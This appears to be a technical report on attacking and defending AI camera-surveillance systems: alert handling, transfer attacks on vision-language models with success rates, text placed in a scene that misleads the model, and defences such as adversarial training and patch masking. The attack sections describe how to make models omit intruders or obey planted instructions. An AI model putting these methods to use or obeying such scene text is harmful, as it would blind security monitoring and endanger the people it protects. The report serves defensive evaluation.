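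Grouping repeated alerts from one camera into a single case that stays open and shows the newest picture would be safer. The jump in alerts is also useful evidence. A camera that normally raises 0.2 false alerts a day and suddenly raises 5 an hour is producing them at 600 times its usual rate. A spider on the lens could cause that as easily as an attacker, but either way someone should inspect the camera before anyone mutes it.

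The Kenwood case shows that how alerts are routed matters as much as how many there are. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the company's app instead of text messages so that everyone gets alerts in the same format, and hold training twice a year. The school system had sent the alert to the principal only for information, but the principal could set off a police response. A system could prevent this by showing the current status on each alert and requiring anyone who calls the police to check it first.

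The case also provides limited evidence about human reviewers. Omnilert's staff passed the image on as a possible gun, and three officials recognised within two minutes that it showed no gun. They may have succeeded because they had time to look. Staff have far less time in the neighbouring Baltimore City district, where 27 high schools use Evolv walk-through scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports 14,000 entries each morning, about 30% of which trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts, or 156 per school, nearly all caused by laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. These figures don't show how many weapons the scanners or the staff missed.

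An operator can measure how often guards dismiss real intrusions by mixing clips of staged ones into the ordinary alerts, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If guards dismissed 5 of 50 staged clips, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. Repeating the test during a simulated flood of false alarms would show how much worse the guards do when the queue is long.

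## Vision-language models that describe camera footage

A conventional detector finds only the objects on its list of labels. If "ladder" isn't on the list, the detector can't help a guard find out whether anyone carried a ladder along the fence last night. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so the guard can type the question in plain words.

Operators of large camera networks want models that describe footage because nobody can watch all the video. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Work in Smart City Applications* (2026) lists three uses for cities with thousands of video streams: incident alerts, written summaries of events and searches in everyday language. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* (2026) adds searches that combine a vehicle's type, colour and location. Both sources are a vendor's account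 of what its software is for and don't show how well it works. The demand exists, though, since Flock already lets police search footage by describing someone's clothes.

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, thinks machine vision will be much easier to use with plain language than with fixed menus of objects and behaviours. He also expects that more people will be able to run vision-language models on their own computers. Operators who do this keep their footage in-house, but the model's parameters may be public.

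One wrong description can cause several failures. If the model describes the climber in the storage yard as "an empty yard at night", the guard gets no alert, the morning summary omits the break-in, and a later search for people misses the clip. Models can make such mistakes without an attack. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models have a strong "normality bias" and often fail to recognise crimes in surveillance video when asked directly for anomalies.

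### Moving one picture's embedding towards another's

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model, which uses them to write the answer. If an attacker makes the embedding of a yard with an intruder resemble that of an empty yard, the language model works from false information. This is easiest when the encoder is public. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents a white-box attack that made a model mistake a military tank for an ambulance, and notes that an attacker could use the same kind of picture against any system with the same encoder.

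Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini don't give outsiders their parameters, so the attacker builds the picture on open models and relies on transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which later work uses as a standard comparison. Its objective is

maximise the average over open models j of cos( fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(crop of the target picture) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

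Here fⱼ is the embedding that open model j computes, and cos is the cosine similarity also used for faces. The attack uses three versions of CLIP, an open model trained to match pictures with captions. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop covering at least half of the picture, enlarges it to full size, and changes the pixels to bring the two embeddings closer.

In the experiments, matching the whole picture brought the embeddings closest on the open models but fooled the closed models least often, because the optimiser had found changes that worked only on the open models. With random crops, the changes have to work on many different parts of the picture, so the perturbation comes to contain recognisable pieces of the target. Perturbations from failed earlier attacks looked more like uniform noise, and closed models often ignored them or described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract".

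Using several open models helps for a similar reason. Suppose one change raises the similarity by 0.30 on the first model and lowers it by 0.20 on each of the other two. The average falls by about 0.03, so the optimiser rejects the change. It accepts a change that raises the similarity by 0.05 on all three, which is also more likely to work on a fourth model. When Li and colleagues used one model instead of three, their scores fell by about 40%.

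### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

Li and colleagues used M-Attack to alter 100 pictures, each with its own target. The attacked model captioned both the altered picture and the target, and another language model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Counting ratings above 0.3 as successes, the attack succeeded in 95% of attempts on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0, 37% on Claude 3.7 and 29% on Claude 3.5. They also labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". Only 13% of GPT-4o's captions matched all of them, so the attack usually made the model describe part of the target but rarely the full scene.

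Those models are now out of date. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested M-Attack and an improved version, M-Attack-V2, on current ones. They found that M-Attack's steps go in almost unrelated directions. Even when two crops overlapped by 60%, the similarity of their gradients was below 0.1. The encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of tiles, so even a slight shift of the crop changes the contents of every tile. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops per step. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all the crops share and, if the rest is uncorrelated between crops, cuts the variance of the rest to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also aims at two extra pictures that resemble the target, and uses four CLIP encoders with different tile sizes.

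The limit was again 16 brightness levels, and the success threshold 0.3. The last column counts captions that matched every keyword.

| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, all keywords, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | 48% |
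| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 35% |

Newer models are not always safer. M-Attack does much worse on OpenAI's current models than it did on GPT-4o, but its success rate on Claude rose from 29% on version 3.5 to 85% on version 5.5, though a different judge rated the captions.

The results for 1,000 pairs are more dependable. In other tests in the same paper, which appear to use the same settings, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna ranged from 58% to 76%. The choice of open models also matters a lot. Adding two that are not versions of CLIP raised the success rate on the three GPT-6 models to between 73% and 83% on the smaller sample.

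A limit of 16 levels is generous. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 44% to 51% of attempts on the GPT-6 models with a limit of 8 levels, and in 13% to 20% with a limit of 4. Some people can evidently see changes of 8 levels. In one study, viewers who knew that some pictures were altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16 levels and 27% at 8, while wrongly suspecting 2% and 7% of the originals.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, went further with an attack called IAU-FOA. It sorts the tiles of each picture into ten groups with similar content and matches groups between the two pictures, with less weight on groups that have no good counterpart. It also optimises over copies of the picture that are darker, brighter or tinted. The team tested it in August 2026 on 1,000 pairs,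 with the same pixel limit but a stricter success threshold of 0.5:

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55% | 81% |

According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier attacks transfer poorly because they rely on the encoder's final layer, which makes them overfit to the open models.

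The threshold for counting a match can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack does. In tests by Jia, Qin and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 22% of attempts at a threshold of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives 2.1% at 0.8 and 0.2% at 0.9. A stronger attack, in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), reached only 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.9. The relevant threshold depends on the attacker's aim. A loose match is enough for an intruder who only needs the word "person" to disappear from the description, but an attacker who wants a believable account of a different event needs a closer one.

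More reasoning has not helped much. The language model can reason only about what the encoder passes on. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 98% of attempts on OpenAI's o3, an older model that can zoom in on parts of a picture. In one published example, o3 marked the central area as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target. On GPT-5, the attack's success rate was 100% at the lowest reasoning setting and 99% at the highest.

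### Words in the scene

An attacker can also put readable text in front of the camera. These models learn from pictures and text together, and they often give visible words too much weight. The attacker can label an object with the wrong name, or write a sentence that addresses the model as if it came from the operator. Neither method requires a computed pattern or access to the video.

The SCAM benchmark tests vision-language models on real scenes containing misleading words, some handwritten. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the words lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average, and digitally added text had much the same effect as real handwriting. The same paper describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to choose text that suits the scene and a natural-looking place to put it. The text still misled models when researchers placed it in physical scenes. *Overthink-Triggered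 Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites another attack, CHAI, in which text in the scene influenced what a robot did next.

The average hides large differences between models. In a digital test, *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) added text to images to make models answer "sorry". The largest version of the open model LLaVA gave that answer in 2% of cases when the text was 8 points high and in 69% at 20 points. Three smaller versions never did, so a more capable model may be easier to mislead. Fainter text worked less often, but at a quarter of full opacity it still worked on the largest version in 25% of cases.

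*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested physical text against wearable cameras at different distances, angles, positions and light levels. Safety judgements were among the answers the text changed most easily. This is worrying for monitoring, where the operator may ask whether a scene is safe and not just what is in it. But a wearable camera is usually close to what it films, and *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods often cope poorly with varied physical conditions.

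Text works only if the model can read it, which limits its use against street cameras. For the full-HD camera in the earlier distance example, letters 10 centimetres high are about 32 pixels tall at 3 metres, but only 5 at 20 metres. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the letters at 20 metres are less than 2 pixels tall. A sign beside a door could therefore work at a size that would fail across a yard. A larger sign would work from further away, but it would also be obvious to a guard who opened the clip, so the attack is most useful where nobody opens a clip unless the model reports something.

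### From still pictures to a fixed camera

M-Attack and its successors change pixels across the whole picture after the camera has recorded it. None of the tests above used a printed version, so they provide little evidence of what a passer-by could do. Someone who controls the video stream has simpler options, such as replacing the intruder with empty background. A perturbation is more useful when the attacker can submit a file that people may also look at, as in the transparency attacks.

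Speed is another obstacle to attacking live video. A light version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics card, about 600 times too slow for video at 25 frames a second. But vision-language models often examine only a sample of frames. If a system uses 12 frames from a stored clip and the attacker knows which ones, preparing them would take about five minutes. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) optimises one perturbation to steer many different pictures towards the same target, so an attacker could compute it in advance and add it to each frame.

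How the system combines frames also affects the result. Suppose an attack fools the model on 60% of frames, independently, and the system checks five frames. The attack succeeds 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if one correct answer is enough for an alert, and 68% of the time if the system takes a majority vote. Real frames resemble each other, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

*FrameShield* (2025) includes an attack on Holmes-VAU, a language-model system built for surveillance that looks for abnormal events in video. The researchers gave it 12 evenly spaced frames from each video, asked which anomalies were present, and optimised the frames to produce a chosen answer. For normal videos, the chosen answer was that two cars had had an accident, and for videos of real incidents it was "There is no abnormal event; everything goes normal." They also attacked a second system, LAVAD,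 through the captions it uses to score footage. The attack on Holmes-VAU took up to 1,000 gradient steps and needed the model's parameters, so it mainly concerns operators who run open models.

*CAVALRY-V* (2025) presents perturbations that follow the motion in a video and transfer between models. They made one model mistake a Mercedes for a Fiat, but had less effect on a question the model could answer from general knowledge. That exception doesn't help monitoring systems, because the questions they have to answer are about the footage.

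Operators also ask narrower questions than the researchers did. Jia, Qin and colleagues asked for a description of the picture in at most 25 words and used randomly chosen photographs as targets. An operator might ask whether anyone is inside the fence, and the attacker would want the model to answer as it would for the same yard without the intruder. That target is closer to the original picture, which should help the attacker, but the perturbation has to remove one small figure from the answer and keep the rest believable. The tests don't show which effect is stronger.

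*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) comes closest to testing a narrow question, by asking models whether a picture and a caption matched. Its attack succeeded in 73% of cases on GPT-4.1 Nano, 35% on GPT-5 Nano and 50% on GPT-5 Mini. These are small models, and the attack altered the caption as well as the picture, whereas an intruder can't edit the question a guard asks the model.

### Filters and a second opinion

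Compression alone is a weak defence. Jia, Qin and colleagues passed altered pictures through six filters before six closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received them. The table shows how often IAU-FOA still succeeded on average:

| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 86% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80% |
| fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 78% |
| smoothing by total variation | 74% |
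| ComDefend, a trained compression network | 62% |
| median of each 3 × 3 block of pixels | 61% |
| DISCO, a trained purifier | 59% |

These rates come from only 100 pairs, and the team chose the attack's settings using samples of that size. Over 1,000 pairs, the undefended rate on the same models was lower, at 75%, so the other rates may also be too high. As with the printed patches, JPEG compression had little effect, but the tests again didn't include surveillance video compression, which is usually heavier.

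Stronger filtering can stop the attack in most cases. Zhao and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to remove it. At a mild setting, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 72% of attempts on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. At a strong setting, the rates fell to between 6% and 8%. But the strong setting comes close to generating a new picture, so it could change or remove a distant figure. The attacker did not adapt the perturbation to the filter in either study, and one who did might succeed more often.

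Operators could check the model's descriptions against a conventional detector. NVIDIA describes combining detector and tracker data with a vision-language model's embeddings, but for search, not as a tested defence. If the detector draws a box around a person inside the fence and the description mentions nobody, the system could alert the guard. This should work well against misleading text, because a detector with fixed labels doesn't interpret written words. It should also make pixel attacks harder, since a perturbation built on CLIP may not fool the detector. But an attacker with access to the stream could try to fool both models at once, much as the heated shirt was designed for two kinds of camera.

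The two models would also disagree when nobody is attacking. If the earlier operator's 500 cameras each produced one description a minute, there would be 720,000 descriptions a day. A disagreement in one of every 1,000 would add 720 alerts to the 100 false alerts staff already review. The operator could limit the check to restricted areas at night, where a missed person matters most. The detector can only check for objects it has labels for. If the operator bought the vision-language model to find ladders because the detector had no label for them, the check would miss a description that leaves a ladder out.

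## Training detectors on attacked images

A detector can check a vision-language model's descriptions only if it keeps working when someone attacks it too. The most studied defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the detector's training data. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared several ways of doing this, using only digital attacks that alter the whole picture. They excluded patches because the measures for faint changes don't capture how visible a patch is, which depends on its size and how well it fits the scene.

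### Why earlier results could not be compared

Winter and colleagues first reviewed published attacks and concluded that comparing them fairly was almost impossible, because researchers had used different detectors and photographs, given attackers different amounts of access, and counted successes differently. EBAD, which relabels objects, succeeds if a box with the chosen false label overlaps the object by more than 0.3. ASC, which hides objects, succeeds only if no correct box both overlaps the object by more than 0.5 and passes a confidence threshold that differs between detectors.

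Even the size limit ε meant different things in different attacks. In EBAD, it is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. In CAA, another relabelling attack, it limits only the change made in each step, so with ε set to 10, the largest change averaged 44 brightness levels. A smaller limit also didn't guarantee a less visible change. OSFD, an untargeted attack, changed no pixel value by more than 7 levels but scored 0.17 to 0.20 on LPIPS, which measures visible difference using a neural network's internal features. EBAD scored 0.11 with a limit of 10 levels.

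Results also depended on the software. Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack, TOG, cut mean average precision from 78.7 to 1.9 on the YOLOv3 implementation supplied with it, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on another. Resizing weakened a newer attack, AFOG, even more. AFOG cut the score of the transformer-based detector DETR to 13.2, but returning the attacked images to their original size raised it to 66.6. Monitoring software usually resizes frames, so success rates measured without resizing may not apply to it.

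### The worst loss an attacker can cause

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on average over the training pictures. Adversarial training tries to make the worst loss small:

minimise over θ: average over pictures x of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation around it is the defence. In practice, training alternates between them. It takes a few gradient steps with the weights fixed to find a damaging perturbation δ, then keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the detector gives the correct answer y for the attacked picture. Because the inner steps only approximate the worst case, the trained detector may still fail against a better attack.

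The weighted-sum detector from the start of the report shows how this can cost ordinary accuracy. The climber's sum was 1.52, and changing all 10,000 pixel values by 8 levels lowered it by 3.14. Suppose 8,000 of the weights together contribute only 0.30 to the climber's sum. They still account for four-fifths of the damage, or 2.51. If training sets them to zero, the sum without an attack falls to 1.22, but an attack can now lower it by only 0.63:

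| | Confidence without attack | Confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| original weights | 0.82 | 0.165 |
| 8,000 weights set to zero | 0.77 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now finds the climber in both cases. But it can now miss someone in deep shadow, even when nobody has attacked the image. If that person's original sum was 0.20, the confidence was 0.55. If the discarded weights contributed 0.30 to that sum as well, removing them lowers the sum to −0.10 and the confidence to 0.475, which is below the threshold.

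### Three losses that pull apart

A classifier's training loss covers only the label, while a detector's usually also covers the box's location and the object's presence. Changing the image to raise one of these losses can lower another. Suppose brightening a pixel by one level raises the label loss by 0.05, lowers the location loss by 0.03 and lowers the presence loss by 0.01. An attack that tries to raise the total loss would brighten the pixel, because the total rises by 0.01. But the brighter pixel would help the detector detect and locate the object, so the image would be poor training data for resisting attacks that hide objects.

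*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) measured the conflict between the label and location losses and found that their gradients differed in size and were not fully aligned. The conflict is only partial, since attacking either loss also harmed performance on the other task. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that one loss can grow without limit and dominate the total, so its method caps each loss and balances the object classes.

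*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) notes that most earlier work on robustness ignored the presence loss, even though the KU Leuven patch was so effective because it lowered objectness. A detector hardened only against wrong labels and displaced boxes may therefore have had little training on the attack an intruder would choose.

Object labels have been harder to protect from attacks than object locations. In examples from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), adversarially trained detectors still placed their boxes fairly well under attack but made more labeling mistakes. The paper's detector, RobustDet, adjusts its filters depending on whether a picture looks attacked. It scored higher than two earlier training methods on both clean and attacked pictures, according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial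 Attacks* (2026), but it didn't recover all the accuracy lost to attacks.

### Four attacks on seven detectors

The 2026 benchmark includes CAA, EBAD, OSFD and PhantomSponges, the attack by Shapira and colleagues that adds false objects. The benchmark has no attack designed specifically to hide objects, because the team found no recent one with public code. OSFD also makes detectors miss objects, but this is still a serious gap for anyone using the results to judge a monitoring system.

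All seven detectors were trained on COCO and tested on VOC2007, another collection of everyday photographs. The table shows how much of its score on clean images each detector lost under attack. The team built the CAA attack on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together, and the EBAD attack on YOLOv3.

| Detector | Clean score | CAA | EBAD | OSFD built on YOLOv3 | OSFD built on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
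| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92% | 75% | 91% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 96% | 73% | 91% | 90% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41% | 39% | 93% | 89% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 55% | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 16% | 17% | 86% | 99% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 11% | 12% | 84% | 76% |
| DINO | 89.6 | 4% | 5% | 27% | 40% |

No detector's score fell by more than 19% under PhantomSponges, partly because the attack is designed to preserve the real detections. The drop in this score is therefore a poor measure of how many false alerts an attack could cause.

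Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, but only the DINO results support this. DETR is also a transformer, and OSFD cut its score by 90%. Mask R-CNN, whose backbone (the network that extracts features from the picture) was a transformer, lost 86% of its score to the version of OSFD built on YOLOv3.

DINO's resistance also depends on which model the attack was built on. The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss to OSFD as 27.3%, but the results include a loss of 40.2%, from the version built on Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN's backbone is a smaller relative of DINO's, so an attacker might cause a larger loss by choosing a closer match. The paper tested DINO only against attacks built on other models. Hingun and colleagues, however, optimised patches with full access to a DINO detector, and the largest ones worked on most road signs.

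### What the training changed

For the defence experiments, the team continued training YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked versions of VOC2007's training photographs. In the mixtures, each photograph appeared in only one version. These are YOLOv3's scores, with CAA at a setting of 30 and EBAD at 50:

| Further training on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
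| clean pictures | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training a detector on one attack often helped it against the others, but not equally in both directions. Faster R-CNN scored 65 against OSFD after training on OSFD, but only 33 after training on EBAD. Mixing the two attacks gave YOLOv3 the best overall protection. Winter and colleagues attribute this to OSFD disturbing locations and EBAD disturbing labels, so the detector has to learn features that withstand both.

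Training on stronger attacks protected detectors better but lowered their scores on clean images further. After training on EBAD with a setting of 10, YOLOv3 scored 75.4 on clean images and 38.1 against CAA. At a setting of 50, its clean score fell to 68.7 and its score against CAA rose to 66.8.

Winter and colleagues recommend training only on attacked pictures, on the grounds that clean ones restore little accuracy and cost a lot of robustness. The Faster R-CNN results are less one-sided:

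| Share of OSFD pictures in training | Clean | OSFD built on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.4 | 6.9 |
| 25% | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| 100% | 74.5 | 65.1 |

Training on a set in which a quarter of the images were attacked gave about 85% of the protection, with less than half the loss of accuracy on clean images. An operator who expects few attacks might well prefer that version.

The scores under attack may also be too optimistic. The team seems to have built its test attacks using the detectors from before the extra training. For example, the YOLOv3 trained on EBAD scored higher on pictures attacked with the weaker EBAD (70.0) than on clean ones (68.7). An attacker with access to the retrained detector should be able to lower its score. Earlier work had similar problems, and *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that existing defences gave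 "a false sense of security".

### Extra misses per 1,000 people

Mean average precision reflects false boxes and how confidence ranks them, as well as missed objects, so the 2.3-point fall after OSFD training on YOLOv3 doesn't mean that the detector misses 23 more people in every 1,000. The benchmark's classification success rate, the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly, is easier to convert into such a count. On clean pictures, YOLOv3 reached 83.8% after further training on clean photographs and 82.2% after training on OSFD.

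Suppose that people fare as well as the average object in VOC2007, that the operator's camera and detection threshold give the same rates, and that a person with a wrong label counts as missed. For every 1,000 people in view, counted in single frames, the misses would be:

| Further training on | No attack | OSFD attack |
|---|---|---|
| clean pictures | 162 | 777 |
| OSFD pictures | 178 | 219 |

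Training on attacked images causes 16 extra misses per 1,000 people when nobody is attacking and prevents 558 when attacks target everyone in view. It reduces total misses only if attacks target more than about one person in 36, which is far more than most cameras would face. But the 16 extra misses would mostly be ordinary passers-by, whom the detector may find in the next frame, whereas a person hidden by an attack is more likely to be an intruder.

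The figure of 16 is also uncertain, since the same comparison gives 32 extra misses for Faster R-CNN. The scores on clean pictures vary for no obvious reason. YOLOv3 scored 74.1 when a quarter of its training pictures were attacked, 71.8 with half and 73.5 with all of them, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

### The price of training

Making the attacked images takes a lot of computing. On one graphics card, the benchmark's attacks took 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA. At that rate, attacking all of VOC2007's roughly 5,000 training images with OSFD takes around 61 hours, and attacking COCO's 118,287 images would take 60 days. A strict version of the min-max procedure would have to repeat the work as the detector's weights changed.

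*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) saves computation by using the same backward pass to compute how to adjust both the weights and the pixels, so each pass improves the detector and the attack together. Training on COCO took 38 to 48 hours on eight graphics cards, depending on the detector, compared with 26 to 34 hours for training against faint whole-picture changes alone.

It is less clear whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy on clean images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a loss for every adversarial training scheme it reviewed. *FrameShield*, a paper on detecting abnormal events in video, calls the trade-off intrinsic to this kind of training. Winter and colleagues suggest TRADES as a next step for detectors. This method balances accuracy on clean images against consistency between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images.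 In *FrameShield*'s tests, however, it improved clean accuracy only slightly and noticeably weakened protection against attacks.

Li and colleagues regard it as an open question whether making a detector robust lowers its accuracy. Their Faster R-CNN's score for finding people fell from 96.2 to 95.4 on INRIA's photographs but rose from 86.4 to 92.5 on computer-generated scenes. The rise doesn't prove that the detector gained robustness without losing accuracy, because it also started from a different backbone.

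### Patches and clothes absent from training

Li and colleagues also tested whether training against faint changes protects a detector from printed patterns. Their own method, PBCAT, combines a faint change across the whole picture with patches on about half the objects. It puts each patch at a random place within the object's box so that the detector doesn't learn to locate the object from the patch. It then divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes affect the loss most.

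None of the training pictures contained the 2019 patch from KU Leuven, the repeating clothing texture of 2022 or a later camouflage design for clothes. The researchers optimised each of these afresh, with full access to the trained detector. The scores are average precision for people, in digital tests:

| Detector | Training | 2019 patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
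| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | faint changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | faint changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | faint changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training against faint changes therefore doesn't protect detectors reliably. It helped Faster R-CNN against all three patterns, but it made FCOS more vulnerable to the patch and didn't help DN-DETR against clothing. *LipSSD* (2026) argues more generally that these methods usually depend on a particular attack objective, size limit and loss, so they may protect less well against other attacks.

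Training on patches alone left Faster R-CNN with a score of 35.4 against the 2019 patch, slightly below the undefended detector's score. Training on faint changes as well raised it to 72.8. In a related test, doubling the width of the training patches lowered the score against the 2019 patch from 78.3 to 63.4 and against the repeating texture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that big patches cover too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains.

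PBCAT did better in all nine comparisons, but attacks still lowered scores substantially. Faster R-CNN scored 92.5 on the computer-generated scenes without an attack, and the adversarial clothing lowered that score by more than a third. The evidence from real cameras is four videos of people in adversarial clothes. The trained detector found the wearer in most frames, but Li and colleagues don't report the exact rate.

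Attackers did much worse without access to the retrained weights, a situation closer to that of someone walking past a camera. Patches from the T-SEA attack, built on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, cut that detector's score to 31.7, but the version trained with PBCAT still scored 90.9.

The method starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on a large collection of photographs. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* found that starting from such a backbone is essential for strong protection. Li and colleagues left YOLO out because its versions use custom backbones and no adversarially trained ones were available. They expect the method to work on YOLO too, but before operators of YOLO-based systems could use it, someone would have to train such a backbone on a collection the size of ImageNet.

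## Finding, masking and certifying against patches

Adversarial training changes the detector, so an operator who can't retrain it can instead process each picture before the detector receives it. Some defences look for a suspicious region and remove or repaint it. Certified defences cover different parts of the picture in turn and compare the results, which can lead to a proof that no patch within stated limits changes the answer.

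### Blacking out the patch

In 2022 Jiang Liu and colleagues published SAC, short for "Segment and Complete". It works in four steps:

1. A neural network estimates, for each pixel, how likely it is to belong to a patch, and marks the likely ones.
2. The marked area usually has holes and ragged edges, so the software compares it with squares of different sizes and positions. It keeps every square that differs from the marked area by no more than a set number of pixels.
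3. It blacks out the squares it kept.
4. The ordinary detector analyses the result.

Suppose a patch covers 100 by 100 pixels, and the network marks 8,200 of those 10,000 pixels plus 300 pixels of background. The marked area then differs from the patch by 1,800 missed pixels and 300 extra ones, or 2,100 in total. If the limit is 2,500, the software blacks out the whole patch, including the pixels the network missed. If the network had marked only 7,000 of the patch's pixels, the difference would be 3,300, and part of the patch could stay visible.

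Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared SAC with ten other defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They built 94 patches with full access to 11 detectors and pasted them into 94,000 pictures. The table shows average precision for detecting people under hiding attacks, averaged over all the detectors, and the lowest score in any of these tests. The last column gives speed, calculated from the time per picture.

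| Defence | How it looks for a patch | Average | Lowest | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 30.7 | not reported | |
| SAC | network trained to mark patch pixels | 60.9 | 20.6 | 23 |
| LGS | sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | 1.2 |
| NAPGuard | detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | 2.2 |
| PAD | large general-purpose segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 | 0.03 |
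| NutNet | differences from what a generative model learned on clean pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | 14 |

NutNet offered the best combination of protection and speed, although it could process only about half the frames of a 25-frame-per-second video. It was only average at locating patches, and NAPGuard was the most accurate. A vendor's figure for how many patches its software finds is therefore a poor guide to how many people the detector will find afterwards.

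SAC depended heavily on the patches it was trained on. Against the cloak pattern of 2020, the detector scored only 4.2 with SAC in place. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, which didn't include that pattern, the score rose to 71.3. Against the T-shirt pattern of the same year, also absent from the collection, the score rose less, from 34.3 to 64.5. *The Unseen Adversaries* argues that a shortage of patch datasets limits the development of defences, and these results support that argument.

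SAC made no difference against one set of natural-looking patches, where the score was 73.5 with and without it. But those patches hid few people even without the defense, whereas the 2019 patch from KU Leuven cut the undefended score to 33.9.

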